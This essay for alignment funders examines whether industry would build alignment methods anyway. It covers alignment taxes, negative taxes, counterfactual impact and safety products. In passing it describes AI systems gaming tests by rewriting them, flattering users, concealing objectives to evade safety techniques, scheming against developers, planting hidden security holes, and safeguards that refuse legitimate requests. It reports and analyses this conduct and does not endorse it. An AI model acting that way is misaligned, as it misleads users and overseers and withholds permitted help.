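# Would Industry Build It Anyway? Counterfactual Adoption and Commercial Incentive as Tests of Alignment Research

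## The alignment tax and the two tests

AI alignment researchers look for ways to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including where they cannot check its work. Some of their methods also make a better product, while others only cost money. A foundation that can afford to fund only one project may have to choose between the two kinds. One proposal might be for a training method that companies would profit from, because customers would prefer the resulting models. Another might be for a way of double-checking a model's work that would take up a tenth of a company's computing budget and win it no customers.

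Alignment research can be judged by whether someone would build the method without it and whether anyone will use the method once it exists. A profitable method is likely to be used, but a company that stands to gain from it may well develop it unaided. Nobody else is likely to develop a costly method, and possibly nobody will use it either. Some people conclude that work on profitable methods adds little because industry would do it anyway. Others conclude that cheap and profitable methods matter most because those are the ones companies adopt. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for "public interest institutions" that might support alignment work, calls alignment work important from both a commercial and a safety lens. Such an institution has reason to ask what companies would have funded anyway.

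Both tests bear on counterfactual adoption, which is the difference a piece of research makes to whether, when and in what form developers use a method. A result that brings a method into use two years earlier has made a difference even if somebody would have found it eventually. Counterfactual adoption draws on two older ideas from the literature on choosing good causes. Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives relative to its importance, and replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person or group did not. A problem can be badly neglected while any one researcher on it is replaceable, for example because a dozen others applied for the same grant.

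### Where the idea of a tax comes from

Capability is what an AI system can do, whatever it is aimed at. A coding assistant that cannot find a bug has a capability problem. If it could fix the bug but instead rewrites the test so that the broken program passes, it has an alignment problem. The researcher Paul Christiano draws a similar distinction in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the transcript of a talk. He uses "intent alignment" to mean that a system is trying to do what people want, and treats competence at doing it as a separate matter.

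The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra burden of building an aligned system rather than an equally useful unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, notes that the word "tax" is slightly misleading, because the burden can be developers' time, extra computation or lost performance as well as money. It also describes the two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system loses nothing, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

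Jan Kirchner, in *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* (2022), credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and its spread to Christiano. The Yudkowsky text usually cited is *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), a page on the website Arbital ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level ability or more). It compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned system, and one that takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, because it needs extra code and testing and cannot always do things the fastest way. He argues mostly by analogy with space probes that nobody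 can repair after launch and operating systems built for security. Nobody had measured the 50% figure, so it is best read as a working premise.

Christiano placed the alignment tax in a larger scheme at a 2019 effective altruism conference. His slides, posted as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), divide "making AI go well" into alignment, competence and coping with AI's impacts. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, noted in *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (2019) that the tax, which he described as an "extra technical cost for safety", applies only to alignment in this scheme.

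Christiano then distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, which, according to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, can mean persuading them individually or helping them coordinate so that they accept it together. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or by finding ways to align the kinds already in use. A developer's safety budget is how much usefulness it is willing or forced to give up for safety. Persuasion, agreements and laws enlarge this budget, while technical research reduces how much usefulness has to be given up. In the opening example, the checking method needs a budget of a tenth of the company's computing, while the profitable training method needs none.

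### Leike's three taxes

A single number for the alignment tax doesn't show what the developer gives up. In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo separated performance (how well a system works), cost (how much it costs to build and run) and date (how soon it can exist). Which of these matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo argued that if the first system past some threshold improves so fast that it takes control, a project that finishes 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In a slow economic competition, those 100 days would hardly matter.

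Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divides the taxes themselves in a similar way. Leike was leading safety work at OpenAI at the time and had practical examples to draw on.

- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it: researchers' time, computation, pay for the people who rate answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.
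- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 the delay was about nine months. By late 2022 OpenAI could get a fairly good model in three, because it could reuse code and data.

Researchers usually measure performance taxes in benchmark points, but it is hard to say how much a lost point matters. Leike proposed converting the loss into inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer. Suppose an unaligned model performs at level Z on some task and the aligned model performs worse. If the aligned model can reach Z by using T% more computation per answer, the tax is T%. For example, if it must always generate two answers and keep the better one to reach Z, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100%.

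A model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of its tasks has a 30% tax, not the 40% given in Leike's second example. The other 90% of tasks still need only one answer each, so the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original computation, which is a 30% tax by the convention that makes best-of-two a 100% tax. The same calculation applies to selective safety measures. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving computation-heavy treatment for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could end in catastrophe. If those tasks made up a full 1% and each took ten times as much computation, the overall tax would be 9%. This approach requires knowing beforehand which tasks they are.

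Leike thought that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch supplier. He pointed to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he granted that the products also differed in other ways. By Leike's estimate, companies might not adopt the high-tax method in the opening example. Even a company with no rivals loses something when its model is weaker, more expensive or released later. Some researchers have since made a low tax a design rule. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to implement a technique when it is simple to add and barely reduces capability, and presents its own method, which adds synthetic text to a company's existing training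 data, as meeting both conditions.

Leike made one large exception, for AI systems that do alignment research for their developer. These systems don't compete for customers, so a heavy performance tax on them may be tolerable. If the research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises that to 11%. Delay would be the bigger problem, since the research has to keep up with the models.

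### Positive, zero and negative

The alignment tax can be positive, zero or negative, and one set of experiments found all three. Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In the passage that Kirchner quotes, its small models got worse on a wide range of tests after this training, which is a positive tax. Its larger models, with 13 and 52 billion adjustable parameters, did as well as before when the prompt included a few worked examples, which is a zero tax, and better than before when it included none. That improvement is a negative alignment tax, where a method makes a system more useful or profitable than it would otherwise be. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that virtually all leading models have shown one. So even for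 one method, the sign depended on the size of the model and the form of the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, sensibly concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume a loss.

Measuring them together is hard because the size of a tax depends on what it is measured against. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the simplest definition, which is the model's score on a general test before alignment minus its score after. A positive result is a tax, and a negative result is a bonus. But a method that did nothing would show no tax, even though it made the model no safer. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this problem by first fixing a safety target and then measuring the capability lost in reaching it.

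The choice of baseline matters just as much. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, because raw models aren't trained to be helpful. The tax is clearly negative against that baseline. But the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may carry a positive tax if they lead the model to refuse legitimate requests. Measuring the tax by user approval can also mislead. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. If users enjoy it, training it away makes the model better aligned but less popular, and the drop in ratings would be counted as a tax.

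Robin Young found no mathematical definition of the alignment tax in the literature and supplied one in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026). A language model's working state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, that moving it in another makes the model better at a given task, and that alignment training can move it at most a distance B. The tax rate, τ, is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. The most safety that training can add without changing capability is B√(1 − τ). At a right angle, τ is 0 and training can add the full B. At 60 degrees, τ is 0.25 and it can add about 87% of B.

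Squaring the cosine discards its sign, though, so the tax rate alone doesn't show what a funder most wants to know, which is whether a gain in safety will reduce capability or increase it. By Young's equations, τ is 1 when the two directions are opposed, and any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. τ is also 1 when they coincide, and every gain in safety brings an equal gain in capability. Young describes τ = 1 as the first case, but treats the favourable case separately, in a result showing that a push towards capability can "subsidize" safety if it points far enough in the same direction.

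The tax can also change as the technology becomes more capable. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) uses yet another unit, the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capability, so a 10% tax means spending a tenth as much on safety as on capability. Some problems have a lasting solution that costs little to apply, as error-correcting codes do for noisy signals. Others, like computer security, need continuing work because each advance makes new attacks possible. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for a typical dangerous technology to peak at some intermediate level of capability, and guesses that the height of the peak matters more to whether developers can coordinate to pay it than how suddenly it arrives or how long it lasts. For the foundation, a method's tax today may therefore be a poor guide to its tax when the method is needed.

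Adoption can also change what the adopter does next. Risk compensation occurs when an adopter takes more risk because a safety measure has made each risky step less dangerous. For example, a lab might release a model sooner because it has a better monitoring tool. Crowding out occurs when a developer does less safety work of its own because outsiders have done some. With either effect, a widely used method could do less good than its use suggests. In the case of crowding out, the foundation may have funded work that the company would otherwise have funded itself.

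## The argument that industry would do the work anyway

The argument for leaving profitable alignment methods to industry has four steps.

1. An AI system that doesn't reliably do what its users want sells badly.
2. Companies therefore pay to find and fix whatever makes their systems unreliable.
3. Those companies have far more money, staff and computing power than any charitable funder.
4. So outside work on the same fixes changes little, and outsiders should work on something else.

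Baumann (2018), in *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, made most of this argument while alignment still looked neglected. His "narrow" alignment allowed for the occasional bug. He argued that a powerful system is of little economic use if it doesn't do what its owner wants, so people would spend huge sums on alignment once the problem became obvious. He expected this spending to succeed because developers can choose an AI system's goals and internal structure, which employers can't do with employees, and because only one of many approaches has to work. He put the chance of success at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for other people's disagreement. He suggested that altruists consider the problems that would remain, such as arms races, malicious use and whether the people in control of aligned AI would care about suffering. He didn't mean this as a criticism of alignment research,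 which he thought people could still justify as a precaution.

Anthropic's resources now far exceed what funders give to AI safety. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public offering, the company has raised $141 billion, has committed roughly $800 billion to computing and took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety that together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with some money counted twice, which is about what Anthropic takes in every ten days at its third-quarter rate.

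Total budgets are a poor comparison, though. The argument depends on companies spending heavily on the particular fix in question, and they may spend nothing on a fault that no customer has noticed. The two sources of money also overlap. The OpenAI Foundation, one of the 13 funders, owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Manifund names Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's pool of more than £27 million for alignment research. Charitable funding may also grow quickly. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37–100 billion a year across all causes, and asks how much of it could reach AI safety and how much the field could use well.

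### Would researchers fix the cause or patch the symptom?

Rohin Shah was about as optimistic as Baumann, for different reasons. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview by AI Impacts, he guessed a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by acting against people, even without extra effort from longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future). He called the number extremely rough and gave it before adjusting for other researchers' views.

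Shah's main reason was that AI would probably improve gradually, so systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and researchers would find and correct the cause. He expected developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He also thought more powerful systems would be easier to understand, since they would probably rely on concepts that people use too. Shah could be right even if safe products sold no better than unsafe ones, but only if people see the danger in time.

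Shah was fairly confident that several people would reject one step of his argument because they would expect developers to fix the surface problem, redeploy the system and hope for the best. He cited fairness as evidence for his view, since a great deal of research followed after people noticed that AI systems were treating some groups unfairly.

About five months later Shah summarised the interview in his Alignment Newsletter, and a reader answered with an example from image generation. Until about 2014, researchers judged image generators mainly by how much probability a model gave to real images. Then a new kind of model, the generative adversarial network, produced much more convincing pictures while leaving out whole classes of image. Researchers switched to other measures, and the reader thought most later attempts to restore the missing classes looked like hacks. Shah replied that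 the field does this only where the results don't immediately matter. Someone who wants a few attractive pictures may not care about the missing classes. He said an example of a quick patch that had caused real harm would be much more compelling.

The fairness example is too weak to support Shah's argument. He said that nobody thought the problem was solved and that companies kept deploying unfair systems, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. So researchers can study a well-known fault for years and it can still remain in products. Shah expected people to treat a danger differently once it was both very bad and clearly real. But people who worry about patches fear a danger that is very bad and hard to see, and the fairness example has little bearing on that.

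The 90% also depends on gradual progress. Shah put the chance of doom at 70% if AI improved in a sudden jump, with much less confidence in that number. The speed of progress matters just as much for replaceability. If progress is gradual, companies meet many of the same faults in weaker systems and have years to work on them, but a sudden jump would give them no commercial warning, and most of the useful research would have to come from people who were already worried.

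Even on Shah's estimate, a 10% chance of extinction remains. In an interview from the same series, also summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could cut this to 5%. Someone can therefore accept most of the industry argument and still value outside work highly, as long as that work addresses problems industry would miss.

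### Cotra's answer

Ajeya Cotra had to face the argument directly in 2021 because the research she proposed looked a lot like product development. Cotra worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, but was speaking for herself. She wanted researchers to get the full benefit of what existing language models had learned. GPT-3, for example, had been trained on a vast amount of medical text, yet it tended to answer a health question the way a random internet user would. She challenged researchers to train it to give the best health advice it could, using feedback from people with less medical knowledge than the model.

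She expected readers to find this "suspiciously close to just profit-maximizing". She granted the overlap and described three differences from commercial work.

- Her researchers would keep the model at a fixed size. A company can often get better results more cheaply by building a bigger one.
- They would choose problems because they were hard, where a company would look for the easiest task that pays. In an exercise she called "sandwiching", researchers first train a translation model with bilingual people, then try to match the result using people who speak only one of the languages. No business would give up its best trainers on purpose.
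- They would look for general methods that still work on a model 100 times larger. Cotra expected companies to rely on hand-written rules and tricks specific to one product, as makers of self-driving cars did.

The last difference has probably weakened the most. The leading AI companies now sell general-purpose models, so a training method that works across many tasks and carries over to the next model can make them money. Deliberate difficulty has held up better as a difference, because a company that can hire doctors to check its medical model has little reason to practise checking it without them, at least until the model knows more than the doctors do.

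Cotra also addressed the objection that her proposal wasn't neglected, since many people want useful AI. She replied that most commercial money was going into narrow applications or into making general models bigger, and that few if any companies were running projects like those she proposed. Her main example was a 2020 paper in which Christiano's team used RLHF to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the posters' own. She thought it reasonably likely that, without Christiano, nobody would have produced a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so.

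That is one person's guess about one paper, and nobody can check what would have happened in 2020 without Christiano. Because he worked at OpenAI at the time, the example is stronger evidence about what a safety-minded employee can add than about what an outside funder can add.

Elsewhere in the same proposal, Cotra relied on replaceability herself. Some critics worried that impressive demonstrations would speed up AI by attracting more investment. One of her replies was that altruistic researchers would partly displace people who would have done similar work for profit. But to the extent that this displacement reduces the harm from the research, it also reduces the benefit.

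Funding has grown a great deal since Cotra guessed that work using human demonstrations and feedback received hundreds of millions of dollars a year at most, and other alignment research tens of millions. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving alone gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and is allocating about $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Not all of this money goes to research. The foundation's own total for 2025 is $351 million, which covers technical safety, security and efforts to bring more people into the field. Human feedback has also become a routine part of building commercial models, as we would expect if industry would do the work anyway.

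### How replaceable work can still matter

Cotra herself expected that most of the practical know-how from her proposal would be developed anyway. Some people had told her that, for this reason, nearly all of the proposal's value lay in testing long-term solutions to alignment. She put the share lower, at between a third and three-quarters. The rest had to come from making work that would happen anyway happen sooner, improving it, or having different people do it.

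The value of having a method earlier depends on when it becomes necessary. Suppose outside funding brings a method into use two years before a company's own version would have arrived, and the dangerous period, when AI systems could cause a catastrophe without the method, has a 15% chance of starting in any year if it hasn't started already. The chance that it starts during those two years is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. The head start matters only in those cases, because otherwise the company's version arrives in time.

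If having the method ready would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, the two-year head start is worth about 1.1 points, or 28% of the full benefit. The one-year head start that Cotra credited to Christiano's paper would be worth 15% of it. An equally good method that nobody else would ever have developed is worth the full 4 points, provided that somebody uses it.

The result is sensitive to the yearly chance that the dangerous period begins. In his 2019 interview, Shah gave a very rough 50% chance of artificial general intelligence within 20 years, which is about 3.4% a year if the yearly chance is constant. If the dangerous period begins when such a system arrives, a two-year head start matters in only 7% of cases. The 28% also assumes that the danger hasn't begun when the early version appears. If that version is three years away, the chance that the danger hasn't begun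 by then is only 61%, and the figure drops to 17%.

A head start would be worth more than this if later discoveries build on the method, because they may all arrive two years early as well. Companies can't always make up the time by hiring more people, since some research has to happen in sequence. A head start would be worth less if a company that saw the danger begin rushed out its own version within months, because the gap would shrink just when it matters. It would also be worth less if the dangerous period lasts for many years, since a method that arrives late can still do most of its good. The economist Robin Hanson, in another of the interviews that the Alignment Newsletter summarised, argued that effort is much more effective once the problem is clear or researchers have a concrete design to work on. If he is right, money spent early produces less progress.

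Outside researchers can also change the form a method takes. A company that trains a model on user ratings can stop when users are satisfied. A researcher worried about systems that nobody can check would go on to test whether the training still works when the raters know less than the model. If companies would never have run that test, its benefit lasts beyond two years. By the arithmetic above, making a method 30% more protective in a way that companies never would have is worth slightly more than introducing the ordinary version two years earlier.

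Finally, Cotra claimed that it matters who does the work. She compared a researcher in close contact with the alignment field to an engineer who uses human feedback to improve Facebook's newsfeed. Both might learn the same techniques, but she thought the engineer much less likely to spend a whole career on questions about the long run. This is plausible but very hard to check. Almost any researcher applying for a grant could say the same, so a funder should probably ask what the applicant would do next that the engineer wouldn't.

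### Where sales and safety come apart

The weakest part of the industry argument is the assumption that the faults that hurt sales are also the ones that make AI dangerous. Some faults do both, such as a coding assistant deleting its users' files. Customers do react to models they dislike. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 (still 45% in three months) partly to people disliking several of its models, along with worries about data retention and a strong rival from OpenAI. But dislike is a crude signal of danger, because users may enjoy sycophancy.

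Customers also can't react to a fault they can't see. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline" as a result. A buyer can hardly pay extra for a property that the seller can't measure. And the market pays the same for a system that behaves well only because someone is checking its work as for one that would behave well unchecked, because both are equally useful today.

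Even without pressure from customers, Anthropic has reasons to look for hidden faults in its models. They write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, and the company told investors that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. The incentive is strongest for faults that would damage the company soon, and weaker for those that would appear only in a much more capable system.

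A company also wouldn't pay for all the harm a disaster caused. Nolan also reports Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Shah's argument about self-preservation partly addresses this problem, since developers don't want to die either. But it doesn't apply to disasters that developers would survive, or to developers who underestimate the risk.

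Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities. Companies also list every risk they might later face a lawsuit over, so the warnings aren't forecasts. But the list gives a good idea of which harms a purely financial incentive would cover.

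Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This balancing would be unnecessary if the most profitable choice were always the safest. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will carry out the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. Anthropic apparently expects some safety measures to put it at a disadvantage if it adopts them alone.

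The foundation choosing between projects therefore needs to know which faults the profitable method removes, as well as whether customers would prefer models trained with it. If customers would notice those faults and complain about them, the grant probably makes the method available sooner and perhaps in a better version. If the method also removes faults that customers can't see, companies might adopt a cheaper version that leaves those faults in place and sell just as many subscriptions.

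## The argument that cheap and profitable methods matter most

A safety method protects nobody until a developer uses it, and Leike's worry about customers switching supplier suggests that developers will avoid costly methods. Even if a careful frontier lab accepts the cost, a careless one can still build a system that does damage. On this view, the research worth funding is the kind that leads to a small or negative alignment tax, because careless companies will want to use the results too.

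There is some evidence of this pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" in an interview that Fortune (2026) covered, and said the company's safety work made it even harder to handle. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic predicts in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Safeguards that interrupt customers are obvious candidates for cuts. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic said its new models' safeguards would step in 85% less often on medical and biology questions.

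Anthropic may have done this by targeting the safeguards better, though, which would lower the tax without reducing protection. And OpenAI released its Astra model with safeguards that it warned customers might slow, pause or stop legitimate work. So competition seems to allow some tax. Competitive pressure is a good reason to prefer cheap methods, but it doesn't show that companies will keep only profitable methods.

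### A method that developers can't afford to skip

AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, took the argument furthest in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. A tax of zero, usually treated as the best case, gives a developer who doesn't care about safety no reason to align a system. AE Studio's ideal is a technique that is certain to remove the risk of human extinction and improves capability so much that anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to use it to keep up. The company calls the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic" and offers its examples only as early, weak cases.

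AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which it thinks the leading companies all adopted because they needed it to compete, whatever they thought about catastrophic risk. Another is process supervision, which rewards a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. As evidence, AE Studio cited OpenAI's o1 model, which did four times better on a test of resistance to users trying to get round its safeguards. But a reader pointed out that OpenAI didn't say in its public documentation whether it had used process supervision to train o1. AE Studio was most excited about "prosocial" AI, whose own goals would include the interests of others. It expected people to prefer such systems because they could trust them, but nobody had built one.

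AE Studio's *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025) compared alignment to solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. It listed ten recent papers as cases of alignment giving a competitive advantage. Several look like ordinary capability research. For example, one has a model generate, combine and refine candidate answers to planning problems. Another averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF so that it loses less of its original ability. This reduces the alignment tax but doesn't make it negative.

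The solar comparison might also lead a funder to choose an alignment method that is expensive now but could become cheap over one that is already profitable. AE Studio draws a different conclusion, but by its own account solar became cheap through deliberate research, government support and growing scale. For decades, somebody had to pay for panels that cost more than the alternative. AE Studio does want government support for neglected alignment research, including computing credits and preferential contracts for companies that use the best methods. One reader asked whether officials could tell real safety work from capability work under another name, which would be difficult, judging by the ten papers.

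### Profitable methods that companies haven't found

*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, an essay from Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, explains why a company might need outsiders to find a profitable method. It was posted on the EA Forum under the name stuhlmueller. The essay defines an "alignment windfall" as an investment that a company expects to help align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) and also to improve its bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. An investment with the same expected benefit to alignment but a net cost over those months is an "alignment tax". A method that pays for itself only in its third year therefore counts as a tax, which is realistic for a start-up that may run out of money before then.

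The essay's main point is that companies choose the best option they know of, but they don't know them all. Start-ups release products quickly and make many small changes in whatever direction looks promising at the time. They also keep their discoveries secret, so other companies may not learn of them. University researchers can explore stranger ideas and publish the results, but many of them lack the data and computing power for serious tests. A method could therefore be profitable for everyone and still go unused for years, and a researcher who found and published it would have made a real difference to its adoption.

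This is the best reply in the literature to the claim that industry would do the work anyway, but it applies much better to some research than others. Frontier labs now employ large research teams and plan well beyond a year, so they are unlikely to miss a small improvement to a training method they already use. They could more easily miss an approach that looks unpromising until someone has spent two years on it.

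Elicit's own example is factored cognition. The system breaks a hard question into small ones, has models answer each separately, and combines the answers, instead of giving the whole question to one large model. People can check small steps more easily than one long piece of reasoning. When a problem is hard to divide, the system can divide up the checking instead. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the accuracy of its answers, so the company says building a trustworthy system and building a valuable product are the same job. That may be true of research assistants but much less true of chatbots people use for companionship.

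Elicit also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. stuhlmueller's essay calls Elicit the best current example of an alignment windfall and ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there. AE Studio has an interest too, since it asks for public funding for the kind of research it does. Its *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* opens almost the same way as its clean-energy essay, but has a title better suited to defence officials. None of this makes the arguments wrong, but both companies chose their own examples and had little reason to look for failures.

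### Usefulness and alignment as one measurement

AE Studio had pointed out that GPT-4 was both far more useful and far more aligned than the raw model underneath it. A reader replied that "useful" and "aligned" mean much the same thing here, because a model that ignores its instructions is neither. The reader illustrated a real alignment tax with a hypothetical case unlike GPT-4's. A raw model sometimes writes professional code with a deliberate, well-hidden security hole, and after alignment training it reliably writes beginner's code with no hole.

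Other readers objected to the baseline, an objection that can also be made to InstructGPT. Training a raw model to answer questions makes it so much more useful that the gain can hide a small positive alignment tax from teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. AE Studio answered that some techniques can be used for either alignment or capabilities, while others, like RLHF, inherently improve both. It added that the raw GPT-4 and the released version differed in far more than refusals.

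That answer doesn't settle whether the safety training itself helps sales. Testing that would require comparing the released model with a version trained only to be helpful. stuhlmueller's essay describes such a version of GPT-4, which the tester Nathan Labenz found "totally amoral" and which once suggested targeted assassination to slow AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version to the public. So some safety training does help sales, at least when it prevents failures that would make the news.

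The same question arises with AI agents, which can check the likely results of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent a better product, while also checking whether it would harm anyone takes a little longer. A company interested only in profit could build the checking system, advertise it as a safety feature and leave out the check for harm. A funder comparing an aligned model with a raw one would see a negative alignment tax, but the company is choosing between the full method and a version without the harm check.

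### Three meanings of "alignment tax"

Even if a method makes models both safer and more useful, safe AI could still be harder to build than dangerous AI. Another reader of AE Studio's essay explained why by separating three quantities that people call the alignment tax.

- The *nearest-system gap* is how much harder it is to build the easiest safe transformative AI than the easiest dangerous one.
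- The *likely-system gap* looks at the systems people are likely to build. It is the expected difficulty of the safe ones minus the expected difficulty of all of them, safe or dangerous.
- The *drag on usefulness* is how much, on average, effort spent on alignment takes away from what AI can do.

Some invented numbers show how the signs can differ. Suppose the easiest dangerous system takes 100 units of work and the easiest safe one takes 140, so the nearest-system gap is 40. Of the systems people are likely to build, 80% are dangerous and take 110 units on average, while 20% are safe and take 150. The overall average is 118, so the likely-system gap is 32.

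Now alignment researchers discover a training method that makes AI better at everything, including AI research, and every system takes 20 fewer units of work to build. Their effort has made AI more useful, so the drag is negative. But the nearest-system gap is still 40 and the likely-system gap is still 32. The easiest dangerous system now takes only 80 units, so it probably arrives sooner.

AE Studio agreed that a negative drag doesn't make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI, but said it was recommending only techniques that draw developers away from unsafe ways of getting similar capability. This is a reasonable reply, but it sets a much higher standard. In the example, a method would have to save at least 40 units more on the safe system than on the dangerous one for the easiest route to transformative AI to be safe. AE Studio's examples show models improving, but nobody has measured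 how the techniques affected either gap.

Another critic argued that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse, partly by hiding faults and partly by making AI more valuable, which encourages companies to build more of it. AE Studio replied that the world is moving towards more powerful AI at full speed anyway. That reply has the same weakness as Cotra's reply about displaced researchers. If companies would have found the extra capability anyway, they would also have found the safety that comes with it, so a funder who claims credit for the safety has to count the added capability too.

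### When something else pays more

Alignment work can be profitable and still go unfunded because another investment would earn more. Suppose $10 million spent on alignment would bring in $15 million, while the same sum spent on making the model faster would bring in $30 million. The alignment work would make a $5 million profit, but the company would earn $15 million more by improving speed. One of AE Studio's readers said that such a case should count as a positive tax. AE Studio thought the disagreement was partly about definitions, and answered that alignment techniques might sometimes be the cheapest way to improve a particular capability.

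Some sceptics doubt that this could be true of research on a model's internal workings, or on scheming, where an AI secretly works against its developers. They expect spending on faster, cheaper or more engaging models to earn much more. A defender of the profitable approach replied that companies have already made the easy improvements in performance and cost, whereas alignment has had less attention. The defender also expected most future revenue to come from agents that do office work for businesses, which care far more about whether a system deceives them than about whether it is engaging.

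Anthropic's sales partly support this reply. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that finance and health-care customers pushed the software company Salesforce towards closer ties with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. But Kahn attributes Anthropic's success with businesses largely to better performance, especially at coding, and says that rivals' considerably cheaper models could become a problem for it. Safety seems to have helped sell a product that businesses already wanted for other reasons.

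The objection about better uses for money has more to do with who should pay for research than with whether companies will use the results. In the example, if a foundation spends the $10 million and publishes the method, the company can earn most of the $15 million while paying only to implement it. It can still spend its own $10 million on speed. Research that would be profitable, but less so than the alternatives, may therefore be a good use of outside money, because the company would want the results but wouldn't fund the work soon. Once the better investments run out, though, the company might fund the work itself, in which case the foundation's money would only have made the method available sooner.

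### Safety sold as a product

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wants people who worry about catastrophic risk to build and sell the profitable methods themselves. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn (2026) defines these products as ones that are profitable and meaningfully increase the safety of AGI. By AGI he means systems that can competently run safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. His favourite candidate is monitoring software that watches what AI agents do and helps their owners control them. He notes that IT security is 5–10% of the IT market and thinks AI safety could plausibly grow as large relative to AI.

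Hobbhahn's case depends on lessons transferring from today's systems to much more capable ones, and from problems that customers pay to solve to the dangerous ones. Some transfer seems likely. Access controls that stop a dishonest employee would also restrict a misaligned AI. Transfer is less clear for a monitor that catches agents leaking company secrets. Its makers can test it on plenty of known leaks, but they would have few confirmed examples of scheming from an AI that schemed well. Hobbhahn calls transfer "load-bearing" and says his case shouldn't convince anyone who thinks AGI safety depends mainly on progress in theory.

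Hobbhahn also addresses the replaceability objection, which is that ordinary businesses could supply safety products if those products make money. He thinks their products would arrive years later, because somebody has to create the market first. They would probably also be worse, because most people who understand the problem work at non-profits or frontier labs. A purely commercial firm would also tend to wait for customers to complain, which is too late for a danger that has to be prevented the first time.

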